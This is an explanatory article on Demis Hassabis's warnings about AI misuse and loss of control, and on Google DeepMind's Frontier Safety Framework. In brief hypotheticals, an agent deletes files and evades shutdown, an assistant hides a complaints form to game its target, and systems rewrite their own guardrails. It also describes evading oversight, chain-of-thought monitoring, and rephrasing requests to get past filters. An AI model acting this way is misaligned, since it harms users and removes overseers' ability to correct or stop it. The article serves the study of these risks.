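# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on two AI risks: misuse and loss of control

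## Who Demis Hassabis is and what Google DeepMind does

Sir Demis Hassabis, born in London in 1976, is a British artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and ran it for almost sixteen years, most of them under Google's ownership. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. When interviewers ask him what could go wrong with AI, he usually says that people may use it to cause harm and that systems that act on their own may escape human control. Because he helps build the technology he warns about, his career and employer are relevant to interpreting his warnings.

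### From chess to protein folding

Hassabis reached master standard at chess at 13, and at 17 he programmed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold millions of copies, according to the Francis Crick Institute. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded a games company, Elixir Studios. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* dates his time there from 1998 to 2005, followed by a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London and a year as a research fellow. His dissertation was on memory and imagination. He found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, had lost the ability both to recall old scenes and to picture new ones.

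In May 2026 Hassabis told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, that he had studied the brain hoping to find ideas for algorithms (transcript in McDowell, 2026). By then he had wanted to build a general artificial intelligence for about thirty years, and he described chess, games and neuroscience as preparation for it.

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. Their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He recalls that the plan confused the investors who heard it.

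DeepMind began with video games because a game has a clear score and a program can play it thousands of times without harming anyone. The first was Pong, the 1970s bat-and-ball game. The program received only the screen image, about 20,000 pixels, and was not told which of them were the ball. It learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring reward. For months it lost every game 21–0. Then it won a point, and later whole games, and DeepMind used the same approach to master other Atari titles. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Some of its strategies were new, although people have played Go for more than two thousand years. Hassabis told Levin that he had been waiting for a machine to produce a novel idea, and that he started the AlphaFold project as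 soon as the team came home from the match.

Proteins are long strings of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years. Half a century of this work had produced about 150,000 structures, out of some 200 million known proteins. In 2020 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the two men have predicted the structure of virtually all 200 million, and more than two million people in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. DeepMind released the predictions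 for free, although Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable as a trade secret.

### The laboratory and its owner

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Google's parent company, Alphabet, is DeepMind's ultimate owner. For nine years after the purchase, Google had two leading AI groups, DeepMind in London and the Brain team inside Google Research.

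Language models ended that arrangement. Hassabis told Levin that the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learned language from internet text alone. He had expected a machine to need experience of acting in a real or simulated world. Chatbots also turned AI into a product that a company could improve with money and engineering. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two groups into Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that the merger would get them to their goal faster. Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, put him in charge of the company's most capable general systems. Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind* that the first big joint project would be a series of multimodal models, which handle images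 and sound as well as text.

Those models are called Gemini. They power a chatbot app and the AI answers in Google Search. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In the same announcement, Hassabis called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google". With that announcement, he became the laboratory's chair and stopped managing it day to day. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that applies AI to drug discovery.

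His post at the time matters for anything he has said in public:

| Period | Hassabis's post | The laboratory's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to January 2014 | Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind | Independent start-up |
| January 2014 to April 2023 | CEO of DeepMind | Google subsidiary, separate from the Brain team |
| April 2023 to 5 August 2026 | CEO of Google DeepMind | Google's main AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini |
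| Since 5 August 2026 | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it and reports to Pichai |

Hassabis made nearly all his best-known statements about risk in the third of these periods, when he was responsible for a product line as well as research.

### AGI, and when he expects it

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term people in the field use loosely. Hassabis uses a demanding definition. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July 2026, he defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". By that definition, a program that passes law exams but cannot learn a new job the way a trainee does is not AGI. In an April interview covered in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said current models fall short of AGI because they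 do not keep learning after training, lose track of details in long conversations, and make elementary reasoning mistakes alongside impressive feats.

He has also suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew up to 1901 could arrive at the discoveries Albert Einstein made in 1905. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) interprets this as a test of whether a system can produce new knowledge rather than reproduce known answers. The test is hard, but it measures only scientific originality, so a system might pass it and still lack other abilities that the definition requires.

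His forecast for when AGI will arrive moved earlier within ten months. In December 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he expected it around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible. In October 2026, by then chair, he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years off and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The early end of his range had moved two years earlier, and the late end about six.

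Hassabis bases his forecast on the progress of AI agents, which he described in May as a practice run for AGI. In these interviews, he has not offered a calculation that others could check. Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously. The forecast can still be sincere, but it is partly a call to prepare. In his July essay, he was more open about the uncertainty than a range of two to three years suggests, writing that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree.

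### What he thinks AGI is for

Hassabis expects enormous benefits from AI. He usually compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but with ten times the impact and ten times the speed, so that a century of change fits into about a decade. The July essay mentions faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy, new materials, and the possibility that scarce resources will no longer limit human progress. He told Levin that he would be much more worried about disease and climate change if he did not think something like AI was on its way. In his view, then, abandoning the technology would also harm people. He calls himself a cautious optimist and almost always discusses the two dangers alongside these benefits.

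The evidence for the benefits Hassabis expects from AI is limited. His usual example is AlphaFold, and he concedes that there are too few like it. He told Levin that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and cure it. AlphaFold is a specialised system that predicts the structures of proteins and does not pursue projects of its own. Hassabis concluded that, if the choice had been his, he would have built AGI more slowly, perhaps reaching it ten years later, and used specialised systems to cure diseases in the meantime. His account implies that much of the medical benefit could have come without the systems that worry him most.

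He no longer thinks that choice is open. "Powerful agentic systems are going to be built", he told Axios (2025) in February of that year, because they will be more useful to science and the economy. In the same interview he pointed out that such systems also become more powerful in the wrong hands. Both risks come from the abilities that make the systems useful. A system that can help with almost any task can also help with harmful ones, and if it can work unattended, nobody may be watching when it goes wrong.

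### The terms

An *agentic system*, or agent, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent told to arrange a family holiday compares prices, fills in forms and pays for the hotel, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only suggest an itinerary.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on a set of regularly updated tests, so a model from a start-up or a university would count if it scored high enough.

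The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. People who have saved a copy can keep using it even if the developer later withdraws the model. Gemini is not open-weight, but Google DeepMind also publishes a family of open-weight models called Gemma, which Pichai said had been downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026.

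*Misuse risk* is the risk of harm from people who deliberately use an AI system for harmful ends. A small example is a fraudster who has a chatbot imitate a grandson's voice by phone to empty a pensioner's account. Hassabis is mostly thinking of far larger cases, such as help with biological weapons. He calls the people who misuse AI *bad actors*, which for him includes everyone from a lone individual to a hostile state.

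*Autonomy risk*, or loss of control, is the risk of harm from a system that acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. This harm can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its files, and the agent deletes the accounts and carries on from another machine after a manager shuts down the first.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intended. An assistant asked to reduce customer complaints is misaligned if it does so by hiding the complaints form. In DeepMind's early work on games, the engineers chose the score and the program found its own way to raise it. This works well in Go, but it could cause misalignment when the score is a poor measure of what people want. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though it doesn't always. In the complaints example, the company can still discover the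 hidden form and switch the assistant off. The danger grows with how much the system can do before anyone notices and how hard it is to stop.

As CEO of Google DeepMind, Hassabis described both risks in an April 2025 interview with Time, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The first was that "would-be bad actors can repurpose that technology for potentially harmful ends". The second, which he called "AGI risk itself", was the difficulty of staying in charge of systems as they become more autonomous.

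How strong is the evidence for each of these dangers, and do the measures that reduce one make the other worse? Could an international body, or an American one funded by the industry, deal with either? Does it matter that a list of two leaves out other dangers, such as job losses? Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, sells its models and competes with other companies to release better ones. How far does that shape which dangers Hassabis names and which remedies he proposes?

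## How Hassabis has worded the two risks since 2023

Hassabis was warning about AI before he began listing misuse and loss of control as its two main risks. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Time's Billy Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise that the material they are holding is dangerous. He was criticising haste, a concern that would apply to almost any kind of harm.

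Hassabis had just taken charge of Google's merged laboratory in 2023, and interviewers asked him about the merger. Nilay Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, presented him as the man Google had chosen to help it regain the lead. Time's interview also covered the merger, and its introduction referred broadly to the serious risks that could come from developing AGI unchecked. In October 2023, Hassabis compared AI's risks with climate change in an interview with the Guardian.

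Hassabis was using the term "bad actors" by February 2025. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, then asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing the technology. Two months later he gave Perrigo a numbered list.

### The Time interview of April 2025

Perrigo had asked Hassabis to describe the worst case. Hassabis replied that science fiction had covered it a lot, and moved on to "the two issues I worry about most".

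On the first risk, misuse, Hassabis began by saying that AI would be a fantastic technology if people used it in the right way. But he also called it "a dual purpose technology", which could heal or harm, and an extremely powerful one. He concluded from those two properties that would-be bad actors could use it for harm, and he cited no incident.

His next sentence framed the danger as a problem of access: how society can let good actors use these systems to cure terrible diseases while keeping the same systems from bad actors, who range from individuals to rogue nations. He called this "a really hard conundrum". He did not explain why, but his wording suggests two reasons. The developer has to tell apart people who may be asking for the same thing, and a barrier that stops an individual may do nothing against a state that can build its own model or steal one. Later in the interview he added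 a third difficulty, which is that once a model is open source, the whole world can use it for anything.

He expected the second issue, AGI risk itself, to grow over the next few years as systems became more autonomous. He asked in one sentence how people could stay in charge of such systems, control them, interpret what they are doing, understand them and put the right guardrails around them. These are separate tasks, since an operator could have a working off switch and still not understand a system well enough to know when to use it.

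The last requirement in that sentence, guardrails that very capable, self-improving systems could not move, is the most demanding. A guardrail is a limit on what a system may do, such as a rule that a shopping agent may not spend more than £100. The rule holds only as long as the agent cannot edit it. A system that can rewrite its own code, or help to train its successor, might be able to change its limits too. In the same interview, Hassabis thought that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was still a few years away, so he expected to meet this problem soon.

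He called these "the two main buckets of risk" and said that if people got them right, an amazing future would follow. The word "main" allows for other dangers, although the promise of an amazing future, read literally, implies that solving these two would be enough. His later answers show that he did not quite believe that. When Perrigo asked about jobs, Hassabis said that the fair distribution of AI's gains, and then people's sense of purpose, would still be open questions.

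Perrigo objected that he had still not heard a worst case. Hassabis then gave the example that people looking for cures could instead find toxins with the same systems. He added that because AI systems can spread anywhere, the world needs international standards for how developers build them, what goals they give them and how people use them. His answer gave more detail about misuse than about loss of control, for which he offered no comparable example.

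Later Perrigo asked whether AI systems would tend to deceive people and seek power by default. "The risks are unknown," Hassabis answered. Winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, disagreed on the question, and he took this as a sign that nobody knew enough to quantify the danger. He said control might even turn out to be easier than expected, but he still thought the risk was significant and wanted researchers to measure it before the systems arrived. He had given a mechanism and an example for misuse, but for loss of control he relied mainly on uncertainty, which can justify research and caution but explains little about how control would be lost.

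### Which words are his

Most reports of the two-risk statement mix quotation with paraphrase, but the Time transcript shows that Hassabis counted two risks himself. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* quotes him doing so again in a 2025 interview with Steven Levy of WIRED: "There are at least two risks that I worry a lot about." The first was again bad actors. The second was "the technical risk of AI itself", by which he meant whether the guardrails around more powerful and agentic systems would be safe and impossible to circumvent. "At least" allows for other risks, but the headline omits it. The headline also adds "existential", although Hassabis had told Levy that he didn't think today's systems posed any existential risk.

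CNN interviewed Hassabis at SXSW London in the first week of June 2025. In *Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, Eadicicco and Stewart quote him on misuse: "A bad actor could repurpose those same technologies for a harmful end." He then asked, almost exactly as he had in April, how to restrict bad actors' access to powerful systems while enabling good actors to do amazing things. The reporters describe the second risk, a lack of guardrails for autonomous models, in their own words, but Hassabis called both risks "important, challenging ones".

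Retellings of that interview changed its scope. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of Google's AI Initiative Is Worried About 2 Things*, summarised the first danger as the use of AI "for criminal purposes" and added voice-cloning scams as an example. CNN's article has similar examples, including hackers who used AI to impersonate US officials. The journalists supplied these examples. Hassabis was talking about the misuse of AGI, which does not yet exist, and he counts governments among the possible bad actors.

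Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg Television at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, which carries Bloomberg's report, paraphrases his remarks about bad actors and quotes him on autonomy. He said that systems become more useful as they become more independent, but may also end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". This wording is milder than "losing control", but it explains the connection between usefulness and danger more clearly than his answer to Time had.

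He spoke to the BBC at the same summit, and BBC News' *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss* reports that he named "two main threats". The Turkish agency Anadolu retold that interview, and its version in Malay Mail (2026) describes them as exploitation by malicious users and humans eventually losing control of their systems. Two outlets reported the same pair from the same week, so it is unlikely that one journalist imposed it. Hassabis was evidently giving a practised answer. The opening clip of his interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, as transcribed by Versolexis, also begins with "There's two things to worry about", but it cuts away before he names the first.

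### The record

The table includes two later statements. One is his July 2026 essay, which he signed as CEO. The other comes from The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026), which reports on a summit in Dublin on 14 October, when he was already chair. The December 2025 entry draws on Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), which covers Axios' own AI+ Summit.

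| Date and venue | Misuse | Loss of control | His examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Time | "would-be bad actors", from individuals to rogue nations | "AGI risk itself"; guardrails that self-improving systems cannot move | Toxins instead of cures | International standards for building and using AI |
| June 2025, CNN at SXSW London (Eadicicco and Stewart) | "A bad actor could repurpose those same technologies" | Too few guardrails on autonomous models (CNN's paraphrase) | None | Restricted access; an international agreement |
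| 2025, WIRED (Windows Central) | "bad actors, whether individuals or rogue nations" | "the technical risk of AI itself" | None | Regulation that is "nimble" and international |
| December 2025, AI+ Summit (Axios) | Bad actors (Axios' paraphrase) | "Missteps" on the road to AGI (Axios' word) | Cyberattacks on energy and water systems | Stronger cyber defence |
| February 2026, Bloomberg in Delhi (Deccan Chronicle) | Bad actors repurposing beneficial technologies (paraphrase) | Systems "doing things that maybe we didn't intend" | None | International cooperation, or at least "minimum standards" |
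| July 2026, essay (Hassabis) | Cyber, nuclear and biological threats, with no mention of bad actors | Keeping control of "recursively self-improving systems" | Cybersecurity problems already seen | A US standards body, then shared international standards |
| October 2026, Dublin summit (The Indian Express) | None quoted | Hacks by AI agents as "early warning shots" | Those hacks | An international standards body; flexible certification |

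### What stayed the same and what changed

The pairing of the two risks is what has changed least in Hassabis's wording. In the Time, WIRED, CNN and Bloomberg interviews, he puts misuse first and the technology's own behaviour second. The order is a habit and not a ranking, since he did not tell any of these interviewers that misuse was the more serious danger. He reversed it once in the Time interview, when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night and he mentioned the controllability of AI systems before access to them.

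In the July 2026 essay, Hassabis listed the risks in chronological order. He wrote that frontier models already posed challenges for cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge", and that the problem of control was "on the horizon". He usually mentions the people who would cause the harm, but here he named only the kinds of harm. That suits a document about testing models, because an evaluator can measure whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack but can't measure the intentions of everyone who might use it.

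Hassabis gave cyberattacks more prominence over these eighteen months. In April 2025 he thought DeepMind had a duty to help governments in fields including cyber defence, but his example of harm was a toxin. By December he thought attacks on infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI. In July he treated the cyber problem as established.

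In Dublin he spoke of hacks that AI agents had carried out through what The Indian Express called rogue behaviour. He had earlier attributed this kind of harm to bad actors, but these hacks were examples of loss of control. He considered them minor because the systems were not yet very powerful, and warned that incidents in the next year or two could be major. Three months earlier he had described control as a problem on the horizon.

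Self-improvement has also become more prominent. In April 2025 it came at the end of a long question about guardrails. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis discussed whether the self-improvement loop that AI companies were working on could close "without a human in the loop", according to Versolexis's transcript, and said such a system carried risks. The July essay included recursive self-improvement in its definition of the control problem.

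Whether Hassabis discusses job losses depends on the interviewer. CNN interviewed him a week after Dario Amodei, the head of rival AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Hassabis ranked that worry below misuse and loss of control. In the essay, he left the economic questions until after the technical ones.

The remedy Hassabis proposed changed most. In 2025 he wanted countries to reach an agreement, but told CNN that this was "looking difficult" given the geopolitics at the time. He hoped that more sophisticated AI would make the need for an agreement clearer. At the Delhi summit, he called for cooperation "or maybe at least minimum standards" when speaking to Bloomberg, and for "smart regulation" and urgent research when speaking to the BBC. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected calls for global governance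 of AI at the same summit.

Five months later Hassabis proposed that the United States start alone, with a body to which companies would at first submit their models voluntarily. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted it running "before year-end" and that the administration's response had been very positive. In the essay he gave the country's economic and technical standing as the reason for starting there, though American resistance to international rules may explain the change. He still wanted an international standards body, and in Dublin he again said that the world would eventually need one.

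His remarks on regulation that October are hard to reconcile. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and notes the contrast with Dublin, where a week earlier he had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. The remarks are compatible if he opposes detailed laws that are slow to change but wants tests that officials can revise quickly. In Dublin he did ask for certification that is proportionate to the risks and can change with the technology. But a government that waits until it fully understands AI before writing any rules would probably be too late for the serious incidents he expects within two years.

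### Where the pair breaks down

Hassabis also names other dangers when he has room to. He returns most often to the race between companies and between countries. He raised it with Axios in February 2025, and in the July essay he wrote that competition was pushing the technology ahead of people's understanding of it. A race doesn't harm anyone directly, but it can leave developers less time to restrict access to a model or to check whether they can control it. He could therefore treat it as a cause of both risks rather than a third risk. The essay also mentions "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time", which he could not assign to either risk because they are unknown.

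On other occasions he mentions only one of the two risks, or neither. His remarks at Davos about the self-improvement loop concerned the technology rather than its misuse, as did the quotations from Dublin. In Dublin he was discussing a series of incidents involving agents, so bad actors may be missing from the report more because of the topic than because he had changed his mind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he also said at Davos that the world after AGI would be "uncharted territory", a worry too general to fit either category.

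Hassabis strikes a different tone in The Wall Street Journal's magazine profile of October 2026. In the version Mint published as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he says of AI's future that "it's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana", and describes himself as in the solutions business. He considers it irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them. That attitude may help explain why he has kept pairing the two risks, since he phrases them as questions that engineers and regulators can work on: how to restrict access and how to keep control.

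Hassabis's latest statement leans towards loss of control. Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), a Chinese summary dated 15 November, covers his conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman on the podcast *Masters of Scale*. Its headline describes recursive self-improvement as frightening and advancing science and medicine as AI's main purpose. "Frightening" is the headline writer's word, and it is stronger than anything Hassabis said on the subject at Davos or wrote in July.

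## Misuse: keeping powerful AI from bad actors

Hassabis argues that access to powerful AI should be restricted because the same ability can be used to heal or to harm. As companies sell or publish their models, more people gain that ability, including a few who are malicious, and society has to keep it from those few without taking it away from everyone else.

The claim that help and harm come from one ability is easiest to check in computer security. Companies and attackers both look for flaws in software, and their work differs only once they find one, when the company writes a patch and the attacker writes an attack. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) covers Google's latest frontier model, which the company says can find critical flaws, confirm that they are real and patch them without human help. Wiz, a security firm, used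 Argon to scan public infrastructure. According to Google, the model found a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed and that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Naming it would have helped attackers if the flaw was still unpatched.

AI developers accept this point about their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes many cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and holds that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks.

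Helpful and harmful uses also overlap in biology, as in Hassabis's example of toxins and cures. A chemist designing a medicine has to know what makes a molecule poisonous in order to avoid it. But turning knowledge into harm takes more steps in biology than in computing. A hacker can run an attack on the same machine that wrote it, while a poisoner still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. Good advice from a model removes only one of those obstacles.

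### What a filter costs

Because so few users are malicious, a total ban would be wasteful, and the malicious users are hard to pick out. Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them want to cause serious harm. The developer installs a filter that catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else. The filter stops nine of the ten, but it also blocks about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for every malicious user it stops.

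Modest improvements to the filter barely change this. For even half of the blocked users to be malicious, the filter would have to catch nine in ten attackers while wrongly blocking no more than about one in 111,000 innocent users.

How much that matters depends on what the ten people want to do. If they want to steal pensioners' savings, banks and police have other chances to stop them, and shutting out 10,000 people may do more harm than good. If one of them is trying to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic, even one miss may be unacceptable. It therefore makes sense to filter a few dangerous subjects strictly and most others lightly.

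An attacker can also get around a filter that screens requests instead of people by rephrasing and trying again. If the filter catches 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within seven tries. The developer can close accounts after repeated attempts or send blocked users to a human reviewer. A reviewer who correctly cleared 99% of the innocent users would leave about 100 people wrongly shut out instead of 10,000.

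Google is restricting who can use its Argon model before it restricts what they can ask. Help Net Security reports that a set of trusted cyber defenders will get the model first, through what Google calls its Fairwind Program, and that they and Google's internal teams will have a version without cyber guardrails. Other developers, businesses and consumers have to wait. This gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. But honest researchers unknown to Google don't get early access, and anyone who breaks into a trusted team's account gets the unguarded version. Google, whose customers include the Pentagon, also decides who counts as a good actor.

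### Why a filter cannot bind an open-weight model

All these measures depend on the model running on computers that its developer controls. The user sends a request, a filter checks it, the model answers, and a second filter may check the answer. People who have downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers without either filter. They have no account for the developer to close, and no reviewer sees their requests.

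Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that training. But whoever downloads it can train it further, on examples of compliance, until it stops refusing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into it or deployed with it. In the invented example, the filter would no longer stop the nine attackers it had blocked. The 10,000 innocent people would also regain access, which is a large part of the case for open models.

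Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can use it as freely as an open one, so Google treats protection against theft as part of preventing misuse. Theft can be prevented, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can restrict their use. Limits are possible only before publication, which may be why Hassabis wanted his proposed testing regime to cover open models as well as closed ones.

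Google's own policy recommends a level of security for the weights of any model with a dangerous capability. The company can depart from that level if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks and that the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. This exception matters in practice because Google publishes the Gemma models.

### The warnings about infrastructure and open models

Hassabis has added two specific warnings to the general argument. One, from December 2025, was about cyberattacks on energy and water systems. The hospital flaw makes that warning more plausible because it suggests that systems people depend on contain serious weaknesses that a new model can find but an older one cannot. It is evidence of what a model can do for a defender, but it does not show that attackers have used AI to cut off electricity or water.

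In July 2026, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have current cyber capabilities and pose what the reporters called "far graver biological and nuclear threats".

For that to happen, the most advanced models would have to acquire the dangerous abilities, open models would have to catch up with them, and someone would have to release such an open model without effective safeguards. Google's tests of Argon, described below, give some support for the first condition in cyberattacks and less in biology. The second depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and Axios gives no calculation for the 18-month figure. The third depends on decisions developers and governments have yet to make, which may be why he said "could".

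The warning is weakest on nuclear weapons, because building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model cannot supply. AI might still help with other parts of the work, but physical controls on the material would remain even if every model were open.

Hassabis warned about open models, but he also stressed to Axios that risks would come from the major laboratories' own future models, which include Google's. The warning about open models is convenient for Google, whose best model is closed.

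### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The current version, 3.1, divides severe risks into misuse risks and risks from machine learning research and misalignment, which is close to Hassabis's own division between misuse and loss of control. Misuse covers three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hassabis does not usually mention manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced its addition in September 2025, and Google still describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

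The central idea is the critical capability level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a severe harm. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause the harm and works out which abilities they would require. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

| Domain | Level | What defines it | Recommended security |
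|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
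| Research and misalignment | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None stated |
| Research and misalignment | Critical (acceleration) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| Research and misalignment | Critical (automation) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

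Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it is to each level. The testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since a determined user would do the same. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case the model improves before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, Google draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the threshold. Google may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

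Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google has to develop safeguards for it. These may include further training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, identity checks, closing accounts, and finding and patching *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Google then tests whether people can get round the safeguards and assesses how much risk is left. For a critical level, it must also write a *safety case*, an argument, open to challenge, that the risk is now acceptable. An internal governance body has to agree before the model goes to outside users. If the model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.

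When a model reaches a critical level, Google must therefore do more work and then judge the result itself, but reaching that level does not stop development or release. The misuse safeguards apply only to outside releases. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights. Google added Level 2+, which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Google recognises that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. For weapons, it reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. Hassabis counts rogue nations among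 the bad actors, but the security his company recommends against misuse is not designed to stop them. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums.

Google's way of deciding what risk is acceptable has a more awkward problem. Google judges whether a model has reached a misuse level by comparing the harm with what would happen if generative AI did not exist, but when it decides whether it may release the model, it can also consider what other public models already offer. If a rival has published an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger.

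That reasoning can be correct for any one release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. It also matters for Hassabis's 18-month warning, because once an open model has a dangerous ability, Google's own rules weaken the argument for strict safeguards on closed models. Google concedes part of this in the framework, saying that some protections would benefit society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them.

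### How the framework treats misalignment

Google's approach to misalignment has changed more than its approach to misuse. The February 2025 version used exploratory warning levels for when a model begins to reason deceptively. Flynn and colleagues explained that the September revision dealt with models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, which could do damage inside the company before release.

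Version 3.1 puts misalignment and machine learning research in one domain. The ability to evade oversight has only a tracked level, and the critical levels measure how much a model speeds up or automates AI development. Google treats evasion as a sign that misalignment risks may begin, and expects those risks to become severe when models can also drive research.

A model that reaches the tracked level gets regular assessments of its abilities, its tendencies and the defences around it, including when Google staff use it for high-risk work. If Google finds the risk too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Google can instead accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous, but that judgment depends heavily on how well anyone can measure them.

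### What Google found in its recent models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still covered misalignment under the exploratory approach. Google covered the subject at much greater length when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon less than a year later. In a summary that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it could not rule out the model "approaching" three levels without safeguards: the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (because of biological information), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

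Google was describing the model before it added safeguards, and "approaching" a level is weaker than reaching it. "Cannot rule out" also reflects the limits of the tests. If a model scores well on every test meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, testers can no longer say it is harmless, but they have not necessarily shown that it is dangerous. Still, Google took the results seriously enough to introduce new mitigations.

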